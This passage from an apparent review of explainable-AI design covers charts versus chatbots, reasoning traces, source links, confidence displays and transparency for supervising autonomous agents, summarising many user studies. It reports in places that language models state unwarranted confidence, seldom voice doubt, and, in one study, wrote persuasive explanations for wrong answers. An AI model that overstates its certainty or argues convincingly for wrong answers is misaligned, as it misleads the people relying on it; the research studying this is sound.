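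In the emergency department, a doctor might learn from such an explanation that the tool often misses sepsis in patients whose heart medication slows their pulse. This doesn't justify any particular recommendation, but it identifies the patients for whom p in the inequality above is high, so the doctor can check those carefully and spend less time on the others. An attribution can at best make each check easier. It also makes the tool look a little better each time it lists sensible evidence, which a description of weaknesses is unlikely to do. Matschak and colleagues similarly recommend that designers state the known limits of the explanations themselves.

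Warning operators about a model's weaknesses works only for weaknesses that someone has already found, and the list needs updating whenever the model changes. The list might also make people too confident about any case it leaves out. A single paper on one kind of task cannot show how serious that risk is, or whether a warning read in training still affects what operators do months later.

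## Charts, prose and conversation as ways of explaining

An AI system can present an explanation to a doctor as a bar chart, a sentence or a reply in a chat window. On average, the kind of information in an explanation makes little detectable difference to accuracy. The form of the explanation can still affect how long a decision takes, how hard it feels and whether people check the evidence.

### Matching the display to the question

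Vessey's 1991 theory of cognitive fit grew out of experiments in which graphs sometimes worked better than tables and sometimes worse. According to the theory, a display helps when its form matches the mental operation the task requires. Suppose a doctor has six lactate readings from the past 12 hours. The doctor can read the 2 p.m. value directly from a table but would have to estimate it from a graph. To see whether lactate is rising, the doctor can look at the slope of the graph instead of comparing six numbers in the table. A mismatch forces the person to translate one form into the other, which adds to workload and can cause delays and mistakes.

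Prose and conversation present facts one after another, while a chart keeps many of them in view together. The sentence "lactate has risen since noon" saves a doctor from reading the graph, but it does not show whether the rise depends on a single odd reading.

### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries to solve three problems about a simulated factory. Some used a dashboard with charts and filters, and the others used a chatbot built on GPT-4o that could look up the same data. The first problem was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required combining more information.

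| | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest task: accuracy, time | 93%, 81 s | 86%, 118 s |
| Middle task: accuracy, time | 87%, 209 s | 83%, 181 s |
| Hardest task: accuracy, time | 47%, 380 s | 50%, 339 s |

The chatbot was clearly faster in the easiest task. The time differences in the other two tasks could be due to chance, and neither interface was reliably more accurate overall. Managers who used the chatbot reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX, but this advantage was less than half as large in the hardest task as in the easiest. (The paper's discussion states that the advantage disappeared, but its own estimate for the hardest task still favours the chatbot.)

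A manager can type the first question into the chatbot almost word for word and let it search. Harder problems require comparing several answers, some of which have scrolled off the screen, while a dashboard keeps the evidence visible. This would explain the results, but so would practice, because everyone did the tasks in the same order and the dashboard took longer to learn. Its users may have caught up over time. The chatbot also did some of the work that the dashboard left to the manager, so the two tools differed in more than how they displayed information.

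Figliè and colleagues asked managers whether they would act on the interface's information, rather than measuring reliance as behaviour, and found no reliable difference between the groups. Managers were more willing to act on the chatbot's information than on the dashboard's only if they could first verify it with another tool.

An experiment on drone security came closer to holding the content constant. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning judged 20 alerts from a system that detects attacks on drone networks. The system was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the system's verdicts. The other two could also consult explanations, including feature attributions and counterfactuals. One of these groups used a dashboard, and the other questioned a chatbot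 that drew on the same material.

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, accuracy was 62% with the AI's verdicts only, 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, only one point below the chatbot group. People rated the chatbot's explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two about equally (4.23 and 4.20). The study did not measure workload.

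RSR, the share of cases in which people kept a right answer against wrong advice, was 0.57 with verdicts only, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chatbot. RAIR, the share in which they switched from a wrong answer to right advice, was 0.35, 0.50 and 0.48, respectively. Taken at face value, the RSR of 0.11 means that people with the chatbot almost always gave in when they were right and the AI was wrong. However, the AI was wrong only six times, and RSR counts only those of the six that a person had first judged correctly, so each person's score depends on very few cases.

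The effect looks smaller in the other figures. The groups agreed with the AI on 74%, 86% and 89% of alerts. If each judgement was a plain yes or no, the average person accepted about 4.2 of the six wrong verdicts with either no explanation or the dashboard, and 4.8 with the chatbot. The statistical tests compare all three groups at once, so they do not establish that the chatbot and the dashboard differ. The experiment raises some concern that conversation makes wrong advice easier to accept, and it gives no reason to expect that conversation improves decisions.

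### Detail on request

Designers can also combine forms in a layered display, which shows a brief summary first and lets the user open further detail. This is called progressive disclosure. The sepsis tool might at first show only its recommendation and the figure 82%. One tap would open the three most influential readings, and a second would open the patient's full chart. A doctor could then deal quickly with a clear case and spend more time on a doubtful one.

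In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared a layered display with three simpler styles of explanation. The layered display showed a confidence bar and a button that revealed written reasons. The simpler styles included prose of two or three sentences and counterfactuals with sliders for testing other values. The participants, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each person saw four alerts in each style.

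| | Confidence bars | Prose | Counterfactuals | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

The two styles with the highest accuracy also demanded the most effort, which is what one would expect if they got people to examine the alerts. The layered version was as accurate as the counterfactuals at a lower workload. (The four-point difference in accuracy between them was not statistically significant, and amounts to about four judgements out of 96.)

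These results are weak evidence for choosing a design. The sample is small, as Rajhans acknowledges, and the styles differed in content as well as form, since a bar contains less information than a counterfactual. No participants judged alerts with a recommendation but no explanation, so the experiment cannot show that any style was better than none. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI was right, so the gain in accuracy may only reflect more agreement with a good system. The paper's "trust calibration" scores come from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the AI, with no comparison to how well it performed. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software and has a commercial interest in such interfaces.

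Layering also has a weakness, because hidden detail helps only the people who open it. When the dashboard showed confidence bars, 42% of participants said they "glanced but rarely inspected details". The doctors most likely to need the sepsis tool's reasons are probably those who already trust it and so are the least likely to tap for them.

### Fluent prose

Language models can write a plausible paragraph in support of almost any answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether such paragraphs help people judge the answers. Across several experiments, 301 people estimated how likely a model was to be right on questions that most of them could not answer alone. In some experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. Long versions typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while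 the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, people assigned the higher probability to the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the prose did not convey.

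The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and they answered only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions correctly. Current models make fewer mistakes, so misplaced confidence in a long answer should do harm less often. But the effect comes from how people read, and a newer model's wrong answers may be at least as well written.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations deliberately written to mislead. Their 205 participants each saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model had written explanations defending the wrong answers in the same style as the explanations for the right ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

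In about 65% of cases, people relied on the explanation. Their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge instead, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The misleading explanations that best maintained trust tended to cite sources or statistics in a neutral tone, while flattery and sympathy generally did worse. Security training that teaches staff to distrust pushy or emotional messages would therefore miss the more effective, neutral ones.

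The near-identical scores make people look somewhat less able to spot mistakes than they were. Anyone who recognised a mistake from their own knowledge would probably have given that as their reason, and so would not appear in the comparison of 4.53 with 4.59. The researchers also removed the least convincing explanations beforehand. The ratings measure trust, so they don't show how many people would have acted on the wrong answers.

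### Showing the model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some interfaces display these steps or a summary of them. The steps do not always match what determined the answer, although they look like a record of how the model reached it. They can still be useful if they give the reader something to check.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer, to five groups of 25 people. Half of the answers were right. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve such problems themselves.

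- People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones.
- With the full reasoning trace, they accepted 75% and 54%.
- With a summary of the trace, which is closer to what the large AI companies display, they accepted 66% and 51%.
- With an explanation that argued for the answer, they accepted 74% and 58%.
- With arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted 68% and 47%.

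People who saw the full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. These results don't support as sharp a contrast as the one in the paper's abstract, which states that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right and that only two-sided explanations improve judgement. The acceptance rates correspond to a discrimination score (d′) of 0.16 for the bare answer, 0.57 for the trace and 0.54 for the two-sided explanation. The main difference between the last two groups is that people who read arguments on both sides were more reluctant to accept any answer. That would suit work in which accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences. However, with only about 100 wrong answers per group, a gap of seven percentage points is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

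The layout of the reasoning matters too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the reasoning behind correct answers in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the traces. People preferred formats that set out a plan first or split the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding the errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the preferred formats, people also reported more errors where there were none, and they had high trust but little willingness to verify. A company that chose a format by asking its users would probably pick one of these.

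People may also judge reasoning by its conclusion. In an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who were given flawed reasoning were less likely to notice the errors if they agreed with the model's verdict and trusted the model more. This is a correlation, so trust may have made people careless, or people who missed the errors may have had no reason to doubt the model.

### Source links and highlighted passages

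A link to a source lets the reader check an answer against something other than the AI's own words. This check can fail because chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent sources, as *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes. More often, it fails because people don't open the links. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Both rates were below 25% on every chat system in the study, yet users were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

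Sources may nonetheless reduce over-reliance. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) highlights a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes what is probably the same experiment. It adds that people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggests that the benefit may have come from seeing a credible name beside the answer. Trusting a familiar name was reasonable in this experiment because the researchers had checked that the links led to accurate information. It could mislead people if a chatbot cited a respected newspaper for a claim the newspaper never made.

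Making answers easy to check does not always get people to check them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when a web search was available beside it. Whether they checked depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Some people checked everything and others trusted by default. To rely on the chatbot appropriately, both groups would need to choose what to check based on how doubtful each answer was.

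An interface can avoid the click by putting the relevant passage next to the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe* by asking 162 people to check 15 details, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full articles, another had the three most relevant paragraphs for each detail, and the third had an AI-written explanation of whether the detail was correct.

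| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Details accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The purpose of the task was to catch mistakes, and overall accuracy partly hides how well people did this because 70% of the details were right. Judging by the averages in the table, people accepted roughly 26% of the wrong details with the full article, 19% with the paragraphs and 59% with the AI explanation. A manager who looked only at the rows for speed and accuracy would choose the AI explanation, because it was the fastest aid and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

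The same averages give a d′ of between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups. People with the AI explanation seem to have distinguished right from wrong details about as well as the others did, but were much readier to accept them. One likely reason is that the explanation included a verdict, while people reading the paragraphs had to reach their own. The researchers also told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer. This may have added to the effect, since it is fairly reasonable to defer to what sounds like an independent check. In fact, the researchers had asked a model to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected when the answer was wrong.

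Passages worked less well for details that summarised or combined several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to a species. People with the full article were significantly more accurate on these details than people with the AI explanation. People with passages tended to reject too many details, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain the whole answer. A layered display could show the passages first and open the full article on request. Irons and colleagues gave each group only one kind of help, so it is unknown how many people would open the article when the passages were not enough.

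## Showing how sure the system is

Users who cannot check every answer need to know which ones are most doubtful. A confidence display, such as the 82% beside the sepsis recommendation, is the most direct way to show this. Whether it improves decisions depends on how the system produces the figure and whether the user can act on a low one.

### What a calibrated figure is worth

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Among all cases marked 90%, the system should be right in nine out of ten. The figure is overconfident if the system is right less often than that, and underconfident if it is right more often.

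Suppose the sepsis tool makes 100 recommendations and 85 are right. One version of the tool displays calibrated figures and another displays overconfident ones.

| Recommendations | Right | Calibrated figure | Overconfident figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 98% | 99% |
| 30 | 24 | 80% | 95% |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 90% |

Suppose also that a check always reveals a mistake, and that catching one is worth the effort of 12 checks. Checking is worthwhile if p × B > C, where p is the chance of a mistake, B is the benefit of catching it and C is the effort of checking. The doctor should therefore check every recommendation with more than a one in 12 chance (about 8%) of being wrong.

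Without any figures, each recommendation has a 15% chance of being wrong as far as the doctor knows, so the doctor should check all 100. With the calibrated figures, the doctor can skip the 50 marked 98%, check the rest and find 14 of the 15 mistakes. Counting a missed mistake as 12 checks, the total is 62 checks instead of 100. With the overconfident figures, the doctor checks only the 20 marked 90% and misses seven mistakes, for a total of 104 checks, slightly worse than having no figures.

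As well as being calibrated, confidence figures need to be higher for right advice than for wrong advice. A tool that was right 85% of the time and displayed 85% beside every recommendation would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help a doctor choose which recommendations to check. The overconfident figures in the table are higher for right advice, so a doctor who learned how inflated they were could still use them.

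Researchers often summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group cases by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For the overconfident tool above, the error is 0.11. Real systems can have much larger errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied an AI that picked out puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. The model assigned its own actions an average probability of 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time, an error of 0.44. When the researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the error fell to 0.15.

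### Percentages, words, colours, ranges and abstaining

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks exact. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, some chatbot users understood it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Only eight people were interviewed, and several of them switched between meanings as they talked.

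In an experiment from the same paper, 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answer either with no indicator or with one of several, including percentages, verbal labels and links to sources. The indicators had a small effect on how people perceived the chatbot, which disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Earlier experiments on a simpler task, judging which colour of dot was more common, also found no benefit from showing the computer's certainty, whether as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1.

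Words take less effort to read than numbers but are vaguer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" differed by 16 points despite their similar meanings. The neutral phrase "I would answer it's" also had a rate of 68%, so people may treat an answer with no expression of doubt as a fairly confident one. An organisation can reduce the vagueness by telling staff what percentage each label stands for.

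Colour can mark uncertainty within an answer as well as beside it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Each of the others saw it shown as a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a number for each step of the argument, or red shading behind each word the model was unsure about. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

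No display improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. With word shading, people agreed with the AI more often (73% against 67% without it), and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. One possible reason is that shading a few words makes the rest look verified. The shading also shows how predictable each word was to the model, not whether the sentence is true. People who saw the step-by-step diagram opened links on only 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information. They seem to have treated the uncertainty information in the diagram as a substitute for checking.

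A range is a suitable way to show uncertainty about a quantity, such as the hours before a machine part is likely to fail. *A Review of Fault Diagnosis and Intelligent Operations and Maintenance*, which covers farm machinery, recommends testing whether such ranges contain the true value as often as they should, which is nine times in ten for a 90% range. It also recommends lowering the system's confidence when sensor data are missing or unlike the data it learned from. Neither recommendation addresses how well mechanics understand a range.

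A system can also abstain by giving no recommendation when its confidence is too low. If the sepsis tool abstained on the 20 recommendations marked 60%, it would be right in 73 of the remaining 80, or 91%. But the doctor would lose 12 correct recommendations along with the eight wrong ones, probably for the patients who are hardest to diagnose. The farm-machinery review therefore recommends counting abstentions against a system, along with false alarms and missed faults.

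### Calibrated labels that made no difference

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested confidence labels under nearly ideal conditions. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles. They compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, allowing for conditions such as rain on the route. A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and the students had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The advice was right 75% of the time. After each mission, the students learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

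Every student completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. In the low version, the screen showed how heavily the Recommender weighted travel time, fuel and discovery. The high version added graphs of the Recommender's calculations, including which conditions it had taken into account. If the Recommender had left rain out of its calculations, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful student could spot the mistake. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so students could not rely on rejecting all advice with a visible error.

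For 67 of the students, each recommendation also had a label, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were perfectly calibrated, since in each set of 100 missions the advice was right in 45 of the 50 marked "highly" and 30 of the 50 marked "somewhat".

| | No labels, low transparency | No labels, high transparency | Labels, low transparency | Labels, high transparency |
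|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| c (below zero: tends to accept) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

With high transparency, students accepted more correct advice and were better at telling it from wrong advice. They also decided faster and reported less workload. Going by the figures, overall accuracy among students without labels rose from about 82% to 86%. But the students did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the graphs showed its mistakes, and they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

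The labels had no overall effect on any of these measures, although the students used them. When the label was "highly confident", students accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice. When it was "somewhat confident", they accepted 87% and rejected 74%. They were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both cases (a d′ of 1.80 and 1.87). The labels changed how readily they agreed with the advice, but because the two labels were equally common, the increase with one and the decrease with the other cancelled out.

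Even perfect use of the labels would have improved accuracy only slightly if students examined the missions no more closely. The formula given earlier puts the most accurate value of c at about −0.2 when advice is right 60% of the time and −1.2 when it is right 90% of the time. The students averaged −0.23 and −0.53, so they were about right on the doubtful missions but too sceptical on the "highly confident" ones. By a rough calculation, accepting advice more readily on the "highly confident" missions would have added about two correct decisions in 100.

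For a larger gain, students would have had to treat a "somewhat confident" label as a cue to study the graphs. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought this might happen, but the labels were no more useful with high transparency than with low. The students had no other task, so they may already have been examining each mission as closely as they were going to. In earlier studies where graded warnings did help, people had a second task, which gave them more reason to ration their attention.

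### Why confidence information helped pilots

An older experiment had a much better result. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a simulator, with a decision aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. According to a presentation published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, the display showed the current level and how it had changed over time.

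Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The two experiments differ in many ways, including the participants' experience, but Tatasciore and colleagues point to how often low-confidence advice was right in each. In the icing experiment, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. A pilot could therefore do well by following high-confidence advice and rejecting low-confidence advice. If there are two options and both levels of confidence are equally common, this rule gives the right answer 82% of the time, while accepting all advice gives 57%. Some pilots did follow the rule, and so rejected low-confidence advice even when it was right.

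Under the same rule, the students would have rejected all advice marked "somewhat confident". That advice was still right 60% of the time, so their accuracy would have fallen from 75% to 65%. Someone with no other evidence, choosing between two options that would be equally bad if wrong, has reason to reject advice only when its confidence is below 50%. Above that level, lower confidence is mainly a reason to look for more evidence or to give more weight to one's own. A system that is right only 25% of the time in a two-way choice should arguably recommend the opposite, so the pilots' result may have little relevance to a well-designed modern aid.

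### Following confidence whether or not it is informative

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from two studies in which 242 people saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence and an explanation when deciding on loan or job applications. The AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of whether people decided correctly. The odds of a correct decision were 2.83 times as high when confidence was high as when it was low. For people who saw a general explanation of the model, this means the chance of a correct decision rose from about 49% to 73%.

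However, this result covers only cases in which the AI was right, where being accurate is the same as agreeing with the AI, so it does not show that confidence helped people judge the advice. The loan study's design suggests that it could not have helped much. In its eight loan applications, right and wrong advice came equally often with high and low confidence, so a high figure was no sign that the advice was right, though participants had no way of knowing this.

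Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, report the full loan study, with 288 people. High AI confidence made participants rely on the AI more and report less mental effort. Outside the laboratory, following a high confidence figure makes sense if the figure is calibrated. If it isn't, people will save the same effort but accept more mistakes.

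In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, a study of people and AI answering questions together, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. People may depend less on a confidence figure when they have better information for judging the answer.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasons matter most when the AI is unsure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft with an AI agent called Daphne. In one session, Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and in the other it gave numbers with detailed justifications. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed version helped them particularly in those cases. The researchers changed the numbers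 and the justifications together, so it is unclear which helped. The justifications are the more likely cause, because numbers alone achieved little in the experiments described above.

Explaining why the AI is unsure may add less than explaining the diagnosis. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty were as confident in their decisions as people who received none (both 5.78 out of 7), and they reported relying on the AI about as much.

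### When language models express doubt

Language models can express uncertainty in the answer itself, but they seldom do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that models favour helpful and decisive answers over expressions of uncertainty. It also cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Newer models may be better at this, but Poelitz and colleagues found that even GPT-5 asked for clarification after only 16.7% of instructions in the puzzle task, although many of the instructions were ambiguous.

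Small differences in how a system's uncertainty is worded affect how much people rely on its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty. Hedges can also reduce reliance on right and wrong answers alike, so that people become more cautious but no better at telling which answers are right.

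Poelitz and colleagues tested how much it helps when an AI expresses doubt specifically about its wrong answers. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI placed one out of that person's sight. Participants judged whether the AI had chosen the intended piece. Those who saw the AI's original messages accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones. Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt when the placement was wrong. This group accepted only 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones.

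That result shows what ideal hedging could achieve, because the researchers already knew which placements were wrong. When they based the same hedges on the model's own uncertainty, the benefit disappeared. The model's uncertainty identified its mistakes only slightly better than chance (0.55, where 0.5 is guessing), so people often doubted correct placements and trusted wrong ones.

### When a confidence display can help

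A confidence display must be calibrated, or users must be able to learn how far to correct it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to make this correction. Their 200 participants judged whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was more common in a brief animation. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 trials, participants found out whether they had judged correctly.

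With an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about as high as with well-scaled figures (86%). Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation:

log[v ÷ (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c ÷ (1 − c)]

Here c is the confidence displayed (not the leaning c from signal detection), and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. General trust in the AI is b, and w is how strongly the person responds to changes in the displayed confidence. At the start, people treated a displayed 50% as about 65%. By the end, those with the overconfident AI treated it as about 13%, because b had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9. Learning was much harder when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of people in that group failed to learn the pattern.

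This correction was easier to learn in the study than it would be in most jobs. The confidence figures separated right from wrong answers so clearly that a perfect observer would have scored 97%, and participants got immediate feedback. An emergency doctor who seldom hears what happened to a patient could not learn the same correction, but the hospital could make it for them by comparing past confidence figures with final diagnoses and rescaling the figures it displays.

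The figures must also vary in a way that affects what the user should do. If nearly every recommendation has a figure between 92% and 96%, the doctor will have little reason to keep looking at the figure. One alternative is to show a cue only when the user seems to trust the system too much or too little. The presentation published by NDIA recommends this based on a 2020 experiment, in which every type of cue improved the match between trust and reliability. The system must then infer trust from behaviour, which is difficult when the right answer is unknown.

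Finally, the user must be able to act on a low confidence figure. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people followed the AI's advice more often when its confidence was high, but made no better decisions overall because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A figure of 60% is useful to a doctor who can order another blood test, call a specialist or watch the patient for an hour. Without such options, it may do little more than make the doctor less sure. In the experiment with medical questions, the single bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not make those answers more accurate.

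## Showing what an automated system is doing and planning

Unlike the sepsis tool, which gives its advice and waits for the doctor, some systems keep acting until somebody stops them. An autonomous ship, for example, may change course around other vessels while a navigator on shore looks after it. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes the navigator's job as monitoring the ship, assisting it and taking over when necessary. The navigator therefore has to know what the ship is doing, why, and what it will do next, early enough to intervene.

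The more reliable an automated system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call this the automation conundrum in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. One remedy is to automate less, but that gives up some of the benefit. Transparency is attractive because it might keep the supervisor informed without reducing what the system does.

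### Three levels on one display

Eight of the 17 experiments in that review used the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed the model at the US Army Research Laboratory and presented it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). An agent here is a system that pursues goals with some independence. The model sorts what an agent's display can show into three levels, which match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

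Suppose one operator supervises several drones, and a planning system proposes sending drone B to photograph a damaged bridge. The display below is hypothetical, but Chen and colleagues suggest most of its features for a planner of this kind.

Level 1 covers the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions. A map shows the bridge, the drones and B's route, which is dashed until the operator approves the plan and solid afterwards. Gauges show B's fuel, speed and altitude. This level supports perception, because the operator can see what the agent is doing without working it out from the drone's movements.

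Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. The operator may wonder why the agent chose drone B when drone A is closer. On the map, the size of each icon shows how soon a drone could arrive, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. A's icon is large, but it is faint because A has no suitable camera. A column of blocks shows how much fuel the plan would use, with a red line at the level where B must refuel. These displays support comprehension by showing the operator what the facts on the map mean for the plan.

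Level 3 shows what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain it is. A timeline might show B reaching the bridge in 12 minutes and finishing in 20, with a 90% chance of success. The band around B's route widens where wind makes the path less predictable, and a yellow warning mark shows that the weather report is old. This supports projection because the operator doesn't have to redo the agent's calculations in their head.

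Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs all three levels of transparency. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome (levels 1 and 3). The SAT model is also narrower than situation awareness, because it covers only the agent's task, logic and predictions rather than everything that matters in the environment. If an undetected power line crosses B's route, none of the three levels will show a problem.

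Chen and colleagues expect a transparent display to lower trust in an unreliable agent and raise it in a reliable one, so that operators accept good plans and override bad ones. They are less sure how it would affect workload. More information takes more effort to read, but operators don't have to calculate outcomes if the agent does, and combining several facts in one graphic may reduce their effort further.

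A display can also combine too many facts. Chen and colleagues describe an experimental icon that used coloured panels to show five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. They point out that operators would struggle to remember all the combinations, and that two icons with different meanings could look nearly identical. Level 3 information is hard to show even when it is a single number. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks slight, although it cuts the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100.

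### Evidence that transparency helps

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir screened 1,575 papers for experiments that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work. Of the 17 papers they kept, nine were about military systems, and the rest included studies of cars, aviation and a nuclear control room. The results depended on the operator's job.

| Operator's job | Experiments | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
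|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the system's proposals | 6 | Measured once, with mixed results | No change | Better at accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones in three of four |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Same or better | Mostly lower | Mostly better |
| Only monitor | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Seldom measured |

Van de Merwe and colleagues saw a trend towards better awareness and performance, generally without added workload. Only two of the 17 experiments found that workload rose. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, the increase was mainly in "physical" workload, perhaps because participants had more text to read.

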